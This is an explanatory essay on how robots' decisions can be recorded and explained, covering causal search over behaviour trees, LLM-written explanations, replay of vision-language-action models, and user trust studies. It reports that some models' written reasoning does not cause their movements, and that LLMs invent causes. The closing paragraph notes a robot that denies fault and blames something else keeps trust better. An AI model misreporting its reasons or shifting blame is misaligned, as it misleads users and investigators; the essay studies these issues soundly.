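| Random trees | 1,800 | 687 | 687 | 3.7 (14) | 0.03 seconds |
| Memory exercise | 200 | 196 | 196 | 9.7 (37) | 0.52 seconds |

The perfect score is unsurprising because the search tries every single change in its model, and the researchers built that model from the same rules as the simulation. The test shows that the software works as designed and is fast enough for conversation, but not that a programmer could write an equally accurate model of a real person's frustration or a real living room.

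The method also assumes that the same inputs always lead to the same result. Love and colleagues ensured this in the simulation by repeating the same random noise in both runs, which isn't possible with a real robot whose wheels sometimes slip. They think this assumption is probably the method's biggest limitation.

Giving 37 reasons for one action doesn't really answer the question either. The average was almost 19 answers for the forgetful user, because memory affected many parts of the tree, and just over one for the frustrated user. Love and colleagues suggest filters, such as one that keeps only the more probable alternatives. They did not test the explanations on people.

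### Putting the answer into words

The owner of the cup won't type a query such as "why(decision = left, decision = right)". Language models can take questions in ordinary speech and answer the same way, so a developer might be tempted to give one the whole log and have it find the cause too.

Love and colleagues tried this on the memory exercise with two models small enough to run on their own computer, phi4 and a version of deepseek-r1. They gave each model a description of the behaviour tree, all the information in the causal model, the raw log and some examples of correct explanations. Each model had to give a single reason in one version of the test and could give several in the other.

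| Language model | Reasons requested | Changed variable found | Explanations that named a non-existent variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi4 | One | 6% | 188 of 190 |
| phi4 | Several | 20% | 161 of 195 |
| deepseek-r1 | One | 45% | 8 of 195 |
| deepseek-r1 | Several | 53% | 31 of 179 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language models. A model allowed only one reason can easily choose a valid one that isn't the variable the researchers changed, whereas the search could return up to 37 reasons. A fairer measure is the share of a model's reasons that were valid, meaning that the search also found them. On this measure, deepseek-r1 scored 59% when it gave one reason. Both models are also small, and larger or newer ones might do much better. Love and colleagues expect the problems to persist even if several language models share the work, but they did not test this.

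Language models seem to be better at looking things up than at working out causes. *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (2026) tested several models on questions about how the programs in a robot's software connect to one another. The models answered 97.9% correctly. Of the 300 wrong answers, 297 were to questions about whether messages could get from one program to another. Nearly all of these errors occurred when the only route was a housekeeping channel called "/parameter_events". This suggests that a language model could help answer questions about what a robot can do, the second-largest group that Wachowiak and colleagues collected, because the answers are in the software's description and not in the history of a particular run.

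A safer approach is to let other software select the facts and have the language model only word them. Chekam, Pastor-Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models*, do this in a simple way. When their robot fails to carry out a command, a language model turns the technical failure report into an explanation for the user. (Their reported accuracy of about 94% is for carrying out commands, not for these explanations.)

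For longer records, the software has to retrieve the relevant part first. *ROS Help Desk* (Katuwandeniya and Widhanapathirana, 2025) describes such a system for the Robot Operating System (ROS), and cites an estimate that 55% of the commercial robots shipped in 2024 contained at least one ROS package. The software watches log messages for errors. When it finds one, it searches a database of past errors and their solutions, first by keyword and then by similarity of meaning. It passes the closest matches to a language model, which explains the problem at the level of a beginner, an intermediate user or an expert. If the user agrees, the software also tries to repair the fault, and it adds successful repairs to the database.

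Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026), in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, control the language model's input more tightly. They use an ontology, a formal store of knowledge with fixed categories and rules. Each fact in it has three parts, as in "Plan X's cost – has a better value than – Plan Y's cost". The rules derive further facts, such as that Plan Y is more expensive.

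In one experiment, a robot arm and a person inspected a tray of 12 metal cases for computer drives, and the robot left a case to the person whenever it was unsure. They completed 18 runs. For each run, the ontology stored the time taken, the number of inspections and the number of times the robot had been unsure. It classed each value as typical if the value lay in the narrowest range that contained at least 68% of the runs.

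The 18 runs make 153 possible pairs. For each pair, an existing algorithm collected the facts and joined them into texts at three levels of detail. These texts were accurate but clumsy. One begins "'Plan X' is cheaper plan than and is shorter plan than". A language model then rewrote each text, with instructions to shorten and simplify it without changing the meaning.

| Level of detail | Average words, before and after | Reading ease, before and after | Similarity to the original |
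|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 28 → 19 | 87 → 86 | 0.71 |
| Medium | 742 → 105 | 68 → 81 | 0.87 |
| High | 1,789 → 132 | 48 → 85 | 0.79 |

Higher reading-ease scores mean simpler text, and a similarity of 1 means that two texts use the same words in the same proportions. The most detailed texts would take less than a minute to read aloud, down from about 12 minutes. This is a real improvement, since few people would listen to the original. However, these texts compare whole runs and do not explain individual decisions. They can show that the robot was unsure three times in one run and never in another, but not why.

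### Where errors get in

The relevant entry may be missing from the record. Katuwandeniya and Widhanapathirana point out that ROS logs do not reliably capture every error. For example, a camera that stops sending images may not produce an error message. They therefore added a program that monitors the camera and laser data directly, and tested it by disturbing a simulated robot in seven ways, such as delaying its images or stopping one of its programs. Their system detected all seven faults. An earlier system without this monitor detected only two, even after they asked it whether anything was wrong with the data. But they had designed the monitor with such faults in mind, and they acknowledge that real faults are more varied.

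Even with a complete record, a language model may pick out the wrong entry. When the models in the memory-exercise test named a valid variable, they gave its correct value only 21% to 58% of the time. Love and colleagues think the models had trouble finding the right value in a long log, where the same variable appears many times. Koeman and colleagues avoid this kind of mix-up by numbering intentions. A search by similarity of meaning has no such safeguard, so it could easily retrieve a past fault that sounds like the present one but has a different cause.

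A language model may also give a cause that isn't in the record. Some of the non-existent variables in the test were harmless slips, such as "UserEngagementLevel" for "UserEngagement". Others, such as "SequenceEffectiveness", matched nothing in the robot's program. A caregiver told that the robot had ended the exercise because the sequence wasn't effective enough would have no reason to doubt it.

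Restricting a language model to a formal store of facts should reduce such inventions, but the model will repeat any errors in the store. In the example from Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues, the slower run has 18 inspections and three cases in which the robot was unsure. Each of those cases should add one inspection to the basic 12, for a total of 15, not 18. The difference may have an innocent explanation, such as extra checks by the person, but the language model repeated the figures of 18 and three without comment, as its instructions required.

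Researchers have mostly used weak checks for these errors. For *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), the researchers read 10% of the generated explanations themselves and found them truthful. They attribute this to the carefully selected information about the robot that they had given the language model. The result is encouraging, but because the researchers had already selected the information, the test left out the hard part, finding the right information in a real log.

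The similarity score in the ontology study is a poor check on accuracy because it only compares how often words occur. "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" contain the same words, so they would get a perfect score of 1, although one of them must be false. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues also checked the explanations for unexpected formats or content, and found one that was 941 words long and even harder to read than the original. They advise anyone who uses the method to inspect the results.

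Katuwandeniya and Widhanapathirana had their system write five reports on each of the seven faults. It named the right part of the software in 83% of the reports and the right type of fault in 89%. A second language model marked the more open-ended qualities, and the reports scored only 18% for identifying the true cause. That cause was always the program the researchers had used to create the faults, which no real robot would contain, so they don't regard this score as a main result. It still shows that a report can describe a fault correctly without explaining it. They say the second model's marks agreed "reasonably well" with their own assessment but give no figures. Three experienced ROS users gave the system an average of 4 out of 5 for qualities such as clarity and time efficiency.

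Love and colleagues' method of scoring the language models would be more useful if a robot used it to check explanations before giving them. Software could reject any explanation that contains a variable or value missing from the record. This would have stopped nearly all of phi4's single-reason explanations. It would not stop "I turned left rather than right because something was 28 centimetres away", since that reading is in the record. To catch that error, the software would have to change the distance and run the tree again, which shows that the robot would have driven on instead of turning right.

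A robot that can run this second check can also find the cause without a language model. The model would then only have to translate the owner's question into a formal query and word the answer, which is the role Love and colleagues suggest for it. The robot may not need a language model for the wording either, since the same paper cites a user study in which people found a language model's explanations of a behaviour tree less understandable and less trustworthy than explanations from fixed templates.

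## Can a record explain a robot run by a learned model?

Software can explain a behaviour tree's choice by looking up the tree's conditions and changing them. Vision-language-action models, which are neural networks, have no such conditions, and they may have no step in their calculations that corresponds to a reason like "obstacle ahead". If one had steered the robot in the living room, the recorder could have stored "turn left", but nobody could have confidently filled in the reason.

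Investigators can still rerun the decision with a changed input, read the reasoning that some models write before they act, examine the numbers inside the network, or show the recording to a second model. Rerunning the decision currently gives the most reliable results, although it shows what would have changed the movement but not its purpose.

### From camera image to motor command

Physical Intelligence, an American company, introduced a model called π0.7 in 2026. It has about five billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. As Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe it, the model gets from "clean the kitchen" to a movement roughly like this:

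1. Cameras supply current and recent images, and sensors measure the positions of the robot's joints.
2. A second network of the same design picks the next small step, such as "open the fridge door". A person can also supply this step.
3. An image generator draws what each camera should see shortly, if the step goes well.
4. The main network combines all this with settings for speed, quality and type of motor control.
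5. A smaller part of the network, the "action expert", turns random numbers into a *chunk*, a short series of future commands for the joints or the end of the arm. The robot often carries out only the first part of a chunk before the network computes a new one.

Steps 2 and 3 are optional, because engineers trained the model to work with any part of the prompt missing. They trained it on recordings of robots and people, adjusting the parameters to make the recorded movements as probable as possible. In symbols, they maximised the average of

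log π(a | o, C),

where a is the chunk of movements, o is what the cameras and joint sensors measured, and C is the prompt. Nothing in this formula rewards the network for moving for the right reason. A network that turned left because of the cat would score no better than one that turned left because of the rug where the cat usually lies.

The small step described in words and the generated images are the closest things to a reason in π0.7, so a recorder should store both. They would show whether the robot was heading for the fridge or the oven. But Ai and colleagues note that "open the fridge door" leaves out how the arm should grasp the handle, and whether the robot's elbow hits a cup depends on that level of detail.

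### Running the decision again

To replay a decision, investigators need the network's inputs, the exact version of the model and the random numbers that the action expert started from. They can replace the random numbers with the *seed*, a single number from which the software generates them all.

Replaying with the original seed should reproduce the original commands, which confirms that the log and the model version are the right ones. Replaying with many new seeds shows how likely the movement was. Suppose investigators of the cup accident run the decision 1,000 times with the original image, and then 1,000 times with each of two edited images (the numbers are invented):

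| Change to the image | Left turns in 1,000 reruns |
|---|---|
| None | 620 |
| Cat removed | 90 |
| Cup removed | 610 |

The cat clearly made the turn more likely, whether or not anything in the network amounts to the idea of a cat. The cup made no detectable difference, since two sets of 1,000 reruns would typically differ by about 20 turns by chance. The owner could then learn that the robot would probably have turned the same way if the table had been empty, which is useful to know even though it doesn't give a reason for the turn.

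The test has two weaknesses. Editing an image may leave traces that affect the network. Each rerun also covers only one chunk, because after a different movement the cameras would have produced different images. To find out what would have happened next, investigators need a simulation of the room.

Exact replay is possible under controlled conditions. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) repeated an entire set of tests on a simulated robot arm and got byte-identical results. They ran each job on a single chip of the same type, with the random choice of words switched off.

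A model on a shared server is harder to replay. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which studies software agents built on language models, reports that a model on a local computer replayed exactly with a fixed seed, but hosted models varied even with deliberate randomness switched off. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) attributes the variation to the server's changing load, which affects how the arithmetic is done. Computers round as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits gets 1,000 when it adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right, because it rounds 1,004 down each time, but 1,010 when it adds the two fours first.

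A replay can also differ from the original decision because it runs on a different chip. *EigenAI* (2026) lists differences in rounding between generations of graphics processors, the chips that run most neural networks. These differences are usually tiny, but they can change the result of a close choice. In *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (2026), a model assigned a code to each of 10,240 frames of robot data on two types of processor, and between 2.5% and 8% of the codes differed. An investigator who replays a robot's decision on a different chip might therefore blame an edited image for a change that the chip caused. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* sensibly recommends replaying the unchanged decision first, measuring how much the result varies, and disregarding any effect smaller than that.

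Replay may also depend on the manufacturer's supplier. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) announced a service that runs the company's models on its computers for other firms' robots, and noted that the company can update those models rapidly. If a robot using such a service breaks something, the robot's log can't contain the network. Investigators could replay the robot's decision only if the company had kept the version from that day.

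#### Which image did the network use?

A large network takes time to compute a chunk, typically tens to hundreds of milliseconds according to *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). The robot keeps moving in the meantime, so it acts on an image that is already out of date. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) expresses the delay as a number of commands:

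d = ⌊δ / Δt⌋,

where δ is the delay, Δt is the time between commands, and the brackets mean rounding down. π0.6, the model from which Physical Intelligence developed π0.7, produces 50 commands a second, as *π*0.6* (2025) reports. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, d is 0.1 / 0.02 = 5, so the robot carries out five commands from the previous chunk before the new ones take effect. An investigator who matches each movement with the latest image in the log would match those five with the wrong one.

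Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed the *Retriever* software to prevent this confusion. On their robot, a camera takes 30 images a second but the network that controls the arms runs only twice a second, so about 15 images arrive between one decision and the next. In ordinary robot software, which of those images the network uses can depend on which program happens to run first. Retriever sets a fixed rule for choosing and logs which inputs each program used, when it ran and when its output took effect. In 100 runs of a simulated bouncing ball, it produced the same sequence of events every time, while a simulation of the ordinary method produced varying sequences.

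Retriever can also log a network's output and reuse it during a replay instead of running the network again. This is a reliable way to debug the rest of the robot, but it can't show what the network would have done with a different image. To test that, an investigator also needs the model and the seed.

#### Would the robot do it again?

Even a perfect replay answers this question only for the network. On a real arm, the light, the grip and the position of each object vary a little. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports that one trained network succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts on a low-cost arm, but in only 2 of 10 six days later. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time, so the robot's surroundings may not have changed. Either way, a few repeat trials after an accident would be a poor measure of how often the robot makes the same mistake. Thousands of reruns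 on a computer are easy by comparison, and they start from the recorded moment.

### Reading the model's own reasoning

Some vision-language-action models write a few sentences of reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they produce a movement. This text explains the movement only if it helped to cause it, so copying it into the recorder's decision field may not capture why the robot moved, even if the text is true and sensible.

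Training doesn't guarantee that. According to *Do What You Say* (2025), engineers train these models to reduce a weighted sum of two errors, one for the text and one for the movements:

L = λ₁ L_text + λ₂ L_movement.

A model can make both errors small by learning to write good text and to move well, without the movement depending on the text.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which produces the robot's movement. In their example, a self-driving car changes lanes and writes that a fallen tree blocks the road. If that reasoning is faithful, the car should drive straight on when someone edits the tree out of the image. They also prove that checking whether the text is consistent with the movement isn't enough to show that it is faithful. Faithful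 text is always consistent with the movement, but a model can also write consistent text and compute the movement another way.

The direct test is to replace the text while keeping the image and instruction the same, and see whether the movement changes to match. In the notation of the ladder of causation, this measures P(movement | do(text)). Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried it on two models in *When Reasoning Helps Action* and got very different results.

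The first was Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model. In one scene, the car was turning left and its arrow was yellow, but the model wrote that it should accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green. When the researchers substituted text that mentioned the arrow, the car slowed towards a stop. They then built a system that steers the model towards more accurate text as it writes. In 300 difficult simulated drives, the system reduced the share of drives with a collision from 15.3% to 10.7%. Over all 888 drives, the reduction was small and not statistically significant. Since only the text differed, the results on the difficult drives are good evidence that the text affects how this model drives.

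The second model, DeepThinkVLA, controls a simulated robot arm. When its text stated an intention to grasp or release something, the gripper moved that way in 9.0% of cases, the opposite way in 14.9%, and by no more than 2 millimetres in the rest. Some of the motionless cases may be innocent, as the researchers looked only at the next ten steps and the arm may not have reached the object yet. The opposite movements are harder to excuse. Replacing the text altogether made no clear difference to success over 100 attempts:

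| Text given to DeepThinkVLA | Success |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| Accurate text | 89% |
| Its own, with the intended action reversed | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

These differences are all within the margin of error, about ten percentage points. The replacements changed the gripper's commands in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the chunks, so the text had some effect on the movement, but that effect didn't depend on what the words meant.

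Trinh and colleagues seem to contradict this. They also used DeepThinkVLA, on ten tasks set in the same scene, and it succeeded in 97.3% of attempts. When they changed the objects named in the instruction, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box", success fell to 11.5%. They then kept the wrong instruction but supplied the reasoning the model writes for the correct one. Success rose to 59.3%, with improvement on all ten tasks.

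The two results are probably compatible. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction intact, so the model could get the goal from there whatever the text contained. This is overdetermination again, as in the story of Rose's fall. In the repair experiment, the supplied text was the only input that still named the right goal. Whether the written reasoning caused a movement therefore depends on the situation as well as the model, and nobody can settle it for a whole type of robot.

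An investigator should treat the text as a hypothesis about why the robot acted. If the robot wrote "turning left to avoid the cat", the investigator can replay the decision with that sentence changed or removed, and then with the cat removed from the image. A recorder should keep the text for these tests, as long as nobody mistakes it for the cause. Caution is also warranted because better driving doesn't always come with better reasoning. In a study by Foutter and colleagues, an annotator compared 200 pairs of responses from an Alpamayo model before and after further training. The later version often drove better even where its reasoning was no better or was worse.

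### Looking inside the network

A network computes in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. The robot doesn't have to store these if replay works, because rerunning the decision reproduces them. Researchers search them for *features*, which are patterns that correlate with something people can recognise, such as the height of the gripper.

The simplest tool is a *linear probe*. It computes a score w·h + b from the activations h, using weights w and a constant b that researchers fitted to examples where they know the answer. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) cites earlier work that used probes to read the spatial relationships between objects from OpenVLA, another robot model. But a probe shows only that the activations contain the information. They might differ between a room with a cat and a room without one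 even if the robot's turn depended entirely on the rug.

To test whether a feature matters, researchers change it. They add a multiple of a pattern v to the activations,

h′ = h + αv,

and let the network finish its calculation. *Observing and Controlling Features* reports that researchers have altered the speed and height of a robot's movements in this way. This is real causal evidence about the network. It doesn't yet explain a particular accident, because a pattern that speeds up the arm when someone adds it may have played no part in the arm's speed on the day. An investigator would have to replay the recorded moment, *remove* the pattern and see whether the arm slowed down.

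Finding the right patterns is also difficult. Researchers can choose a feature in advance, such as height, and check the result against the robot's true height, but they will then find only what they thought to look for. A recorder with a fixed list of fields has the same limitation. Alternatively, they can use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into a few active features at a time without being told what to look for. Other researchers have applied one to π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, and checked its features by adding and removing them. These features have no names, so people usually label them by looking at the episodes in which they are most active. The labels can be wrong. A feature labelled "cat" might respond to anything low and furry, so a record could show that the robot turned to avoid a cat when it was avoiding a slipper.

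*Observing and Controlling Features* describes this area as "significantly underexplored". *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that similar concepts are hard to compare across models, so investigators may have to find and label the features again for each new version. For now, editing the image is a better first test than editing the network, because everyone can see what has changed.

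### Having a second model judge the recording

A general-purpose AI model can use video of a failed task to describe what went wrong, even without access to the robot's neural network. REFLECT, an early system of this kind published by Liu, Bahety and Song in 2023, summarised a robot's experiences to explain and correct its failures. Its failure dataset, RoboFail, contained videos and covered eight types of failure.

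Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *RoboFAC*, built a larger dataset and trained a model on it. They collected 9,440 failed attempts, 8,960 of them in simulation and 480 on a real arm, along with 1,282 successful ones. The tasks ranged from pushing a cube to putting a cup in a microwave and closing the door. Each failure belongs to one of six types:

| Level | Types of failure |
|---|---|
| Planning the task | Skipped step, wrong object |
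| Planning the movement | Wrong position, wrong orientation |
| Carrying it out | Poor grip, wrong timing |

The dataset has about 78,000 questions and answers about these videos, such as whether the task succeeded, at which step it failed, why, and how the robot could recover. Ye and colleagues trained two sizes of an open model, Qwen2.5-VL, on 60,000 of the simulated examples, and tested them on the rest and on the real videos. These are the scores out of 100 for the larger version and three other models:

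| Model | All tasks | Real-world tasks |
|---|---|---|
| RoboFAC-7B | 79.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-4o | 57.4 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 51.1 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before the training | 27.5 | 51.0 |

The training clearly helped, but the trained model's lead over GPT-4o shrinks to three points on real videos, the kind an investigator would have. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 are now old models, so the table doesn't show whether a specialised model still has an advantage.

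In one test, RoboFAC monitored a real arm on four tasks and suggested corrections when it failed. With up to five attempts, the arm succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 56% using GPT-4o's suggestions and 48% without suggestions. This suggests the diagnoses are often good enough to act on, but a correction such as "move further left" can work even if the model has not identified why the arm went too far right.

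The scores measure explanation less well than they appear to. GPT-4o wrote the reference answers to the questions about why a task failed, using the video and a description of the error, and another language model marked the responses. Ye and colleagues also created the simulated failures by inserting faulty code into a hand-written program, so the correct answer is always a fault in the movement, such as a wrong position, and never a fault in a neural network. An investigator can use a second model of this kind to find out that the gripper went to the wrong place, which saves hours of watching video, but not to find out what in the first model sent it there.

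The cup accident would not be in the dataset. To remove spurious failures, Ye and colleagues discarded simulated runs in which the robot unexpectedly collided with something or its surroundings changed unexpectedly. That was reasonable for studying failed tasks, but it removes the cases most relevant to accidents, because a robot can deliver the laundry and still break a cup on the way.

### Should robots that could hurt someone use inspectable controllers?

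One way to avoid these difficulties is to allow only controllers that people can inspect, such as behaviour trees and planners, wherever a robot could do harm. A recorder could then store the actual reason for each decision, and engineers could correct a bad rule directly instead of retraining a network and hoping that fixes the problem. The usual objection is that such controllers can't yet do the same work as learned models. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 folds laundry, peels vegetables and makes espresso. It would be very hard to write down in advance the conditions and actions for folding every crumpled shirt.

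Tests by Zhao and colleagues suggest that an inspectable structure can make a robot more capable, at least on tasks that require it to remember where it has looked. Their robot had to find a named spice in one of four closed drawers and season some food with it. Learned networks plan the task and move the arms, but the software between them records whether each drawer contains the spice ("yes", "no" or "unknown") and follows a plan with written conditions. The combined system completed 73% of the task on average, while π0.5 on its own completed none of it. In a second task, taking objects out of a shopping bag, the combined system scored 100% and π0.5 scored 41%. The comparison was rather one-sided, because the networks on their own had no memory of where they had looked.

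This design would give an investigator a faithful answer to "Why did you open the second drawer?", namely that "no" was recorded for the first drawer. It would not explain why the hand missed the handle. Zhao and colleagues thought that most of the trouble in their runs came from the networks that moved the arms, which nobody can inspect.

Engineers could also put a small hand-written program between the network and the motors to limit speed and force, or to stop the arm when someone comes too close. Its record would be easy to read, and it could prevent some injuries whatever the network did. It would still depend on sensors, and probably on another network, to detect people. A readable rule can also be a bad one, like the rule that delayed emergency braking for a second in Tempe, which anyone with access to Uber's software could have read.

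It seems justified now to require such limits for robots that work near people. Requiring the whole controller to be inspectable would rule out much of what people want household robots for, and a given task may not be dangerous enough to justify that loss. The requirement would be justified for a task that an inspectable controller already does well, such as driving a trolley along a hospital corridor.

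### What a complete record would settle

Suppose the robot in the living room had run on a learned model, and its recorder had kept everything needed for a replay. Investigators could establish what the cameras recorded, which image the network used, what commands it sent and how the motors responded. They could estimate how often the same network would turn the robot left in the same situation, and which objects in the image affected the turn. This may be enough of an explanation for the owner of the cup, and for an engineer deciding whether to withdraw the model from other homes.

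They could not say what general rule, if any, the network had followed, or be sure how it would behave in a different room. They also could not say why it had learned to respond this way, because the answer lies in the training data, which no robot carries. Even the developer may not know. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes how Physical Intelligence searched its data after its model π0.7 had loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer with step-by-step coaching. The company found two episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, and some from a public dataset, including one in which a robot arm put a bottle into an air fryer's drawer. It considered these quite different from the new task, while The Decoder thought them very close. The company conceded that with so much data it can hardly be certain which tasks are new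 to the model. If the developer can't be sure whether a task was in the training data, an outside investigator has little chance of tracing one bad turn to the recordings that led to it.

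## Who needs an explanation, and does it help them?

An engineer deciding whether to withdraw a robot from thousands of homes can make good use of 1,000 reruns of one left turn. The owner of the cup it broke probably wants a one-sentence explanation, and a guest who saw the cup fall may only want to know how far to stay from the robot's arms. IEEE 7001 allows for these different needs by setting separate requirements for five groups of people. The standard is active, and IEEE's board approved it in December 2021 (IEEE, 2022).

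### Five groups, each with its own scale

In their 2021 paper on the draft, Winfield and colleagues describe what each group needs:

- *Users* need to understand what the robot is doing and why, so that they can predict what it will do next.
- *The wider public and bystanders* need a basic understanding of the machines they share streets and workplaces with.
- *Safety certifiers* need evidence of how the maker tested the robot. At higher levels this may include the source code and the origin of any training data.
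- *Accident investigators* need details of the events before an accident and, ideally, of the robot's internal decisions.
- *Lawyers and expert witnesses* need to interpret the investigators' findings, and may also want to know how the company manages quality and ethical risks.

Each group has a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most achievable). The paper shortens the levels for users and investigators and gives them only for robots, so the wording of the final standard may differ.

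| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that captures and plays back the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and motor outputs |
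| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in an open or industry-standard format that also includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if …?" function | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Software tools that help investigators visualise the log |

Each level for investigators includes all the levels below it, but the levels for users don't, so a maker could offer the "why" function without a manual.

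In 2021 no standard log format existed for robots in general, so they could not reach level 3 for investigators. The 2022 draft for the ethical black box supplies a format, but a robot could conform to it without reaching even level 2, because the fields for sensor readings and motor positions are optional. A robot steered by a learned model could hardly reach level 4, since nobody can state its reasons with confidence. It would then miss level 5 too, however good its software for replaying the log. The order of levels 4 and 5 seems wrong, because such software would have helped the investigators of the staged exoskeleton accident, whose log contained no decisions.

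A robot complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a manual would be enough. Winfield and colleagues say that simply calling a robot "compliant" would be misleading, and that an assessment should give its level for every group. Even then, the assessor checks only whether a feature is present, not whether it helps anyone understand the robot better.

### A vacuum cleaner for hospitals

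The paper applies the scales to nextVac, an invented company that makes robot vacuum cleaners for homes and now wants to sell one to hospitals, clinics and care homes. Before designing it, the company decides what level each group needs:

| Group | Level | What the company would provide |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual and an interactive online guide |
| Public and bystanders | 1 and 2 | An obviously mechanical design, lights and sounds that indicate what the robot is doing, visible cues to where its sensors are, and public information about the data it stores |
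| Safety certifiers | 3 | Safety certification, a description of how the company validated the robot, and a simulation of it |
| Accident investigators | 3 | A log that includes high-level decisions |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4 | Certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance, and complete records of all three |

The robot scores highest for lawyers and lowest for the people who clean with it or walk past it. The lawyers' level 4 concerns the company's paperwork, and a company could reach it with a robot whose individual actions nobody can explain, so the score doesn't mean that lawyers would understand the robot twice as well. Averaging the five scores or advertising the best one would therefore make no sense.

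The company also has to justify what it leaves out, which is a useful part of the method. It omits the "why" function because the robot has only a few behaviours, which lights and sounds can indicate. That seems reasonable. It omits the reasons for decisions from the log because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn, which is less convincing. If the robot stops across a doorway and a patient trips over it, investigators won't be able to tell from "stop" in the log whether it had detected the patient or a speck of dirt on its sensor.

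The paper's other example is RoboTED, an imaginary talking teddy bear. It reaches level 2 for investigators only because an earlier risk assessment recommended adding a recorder. It reaches level 1 for bystanders by announcing that it is a robot whenever it wakes up. It has no "why" function, although the hazards listed in the risk assessment include the child and the parents trusting it too much.

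### Does an explanation change what people understand or do?

Winfield and colleagues write that transparency for users "both builds and calibrates confidence in the system". These aims can conflict when a robot is unreliable, because calibrating users' confidence then means lowering it.

*Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025) tested an explanation that drew on a robot's records. In the study, 176 people watched a video in which a home health robot tells its user at 4 p.m. to take medicine, and the user, who remembers the time as 5 p.m., questions this. In one version the robot just states the time. In another it gives a detailed explanation from its system records, which mention an iPad and the family's shared account. The viewers then imagined themselves as the user, decided when to take the medicine and gave the reason they thought most likely for the disagreement.

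| | Bare statement | Explanation from records |
|---|---|---|
| Blamed a mistake by the user | 50% | 22% |
| Thought someone else had changed the information | 5% | 35% |
| Blamed the robot | 20% | 19% |
| Would take the medicine at the robot's time, among those who chose 4 or 5 p.m. | 73% | 63% |

The explanation clearly changed what people thought had happened. The difference in their decisions could easily be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a real effect. It had 83 people in each group and would have needed about 290 to detect a difference of this size reliably. An effect is plausible, because only 34% of those who suspected another person followed the robot, compared with 87% of those who blamed the user. Trust ratings didn't differ significantly either, and viewers didn't rate the robot that cited its records as more transparent.

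Other studies suggest that the content of an explanation matters more than its presence. A review in *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) cites one experiment in which robots' explanations may not have improved understanding or decisions, and another in which explanations at several levels of detail helped people understand. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), people rated a richer explanation of a robot's route as more complete than another version. They also rated the robot as more dependable, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of questions asked, which is needed because some differences can appear by chance when there are many questions.

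People can also find an explanation complete without understanding the robot. *HiBRIDGE* (2026) describes a better test of understanding, in which people watch clips of a robot talking with two others and work out what it will decide. Someone who understands a robot should be able to predict what it will do, and Winfield and colleagues expect the user of a care robot to benefit in this way.

### Matching the detail to the person

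*Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) recommends simple explanations for everyday users and detailed ones for developers. The same user's needs also change over time. A nurse who has already heard several times why the patrol robot stops at a closed door doesn't need the full explanation again.

*Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* describes software that keeps a list of what each user has learned from the robot. When someone asks a question, a language model first writes a full explanation. The software then searches the list for related facts and estimates the probability that the user still remembers each one:

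P = e^(−λt),

where t is the time since the user learned it and λ is the rate of forgetting. If λ is such that the probability falls to 90% after a week, it will be about 64% after 30 days. The language model then shortens the explanation, and shortens it more if the user probably remembers the facts. If the software finds nothing related, the user gets the full version.

In tests on invented conversations about a kitchen robot and a hospital patrol robot, the best version of this approach cut explanations by 39% when the simulated user had learned about the topic a week earlier, and by only 2.5% when the topic was new. After a month the figures were 26% and 4%. This is the right pattern, although the search found only about half of the relevant facts.

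No people took part in the test, so it shows that the software shortens the right explanations but not that anyone understands the short ones. The software also assumes that users learn what the robot tells them, which would be a poor assumption for Rose, who didn't understand her care robot's requests for help. Engineers can set a faster rate of forgetting for older people, but changing the rate doesn't account for something a person never took in. The planned study with real users should test what they know as well as whether they like the explanations. In the meantime, a robot could easily offer the full explanation on request and log which version the person heard.

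### Can an explanation win trust that a robot doesn't deserve?

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimates how people's trust changes when a robot fails to deliver something. When the robot gave a long explanation of the mistake and said how it was fixing it, people with low trust had a 10% chance of moving to high trust, and people with high trust had a 74% chance of keeping it. A denial that shifted the blame preserved high trust better than the long explanation did. A company that mainly wants to keep its satisfied customers therefore has some reason to build a robot that denies fault and blames something else.

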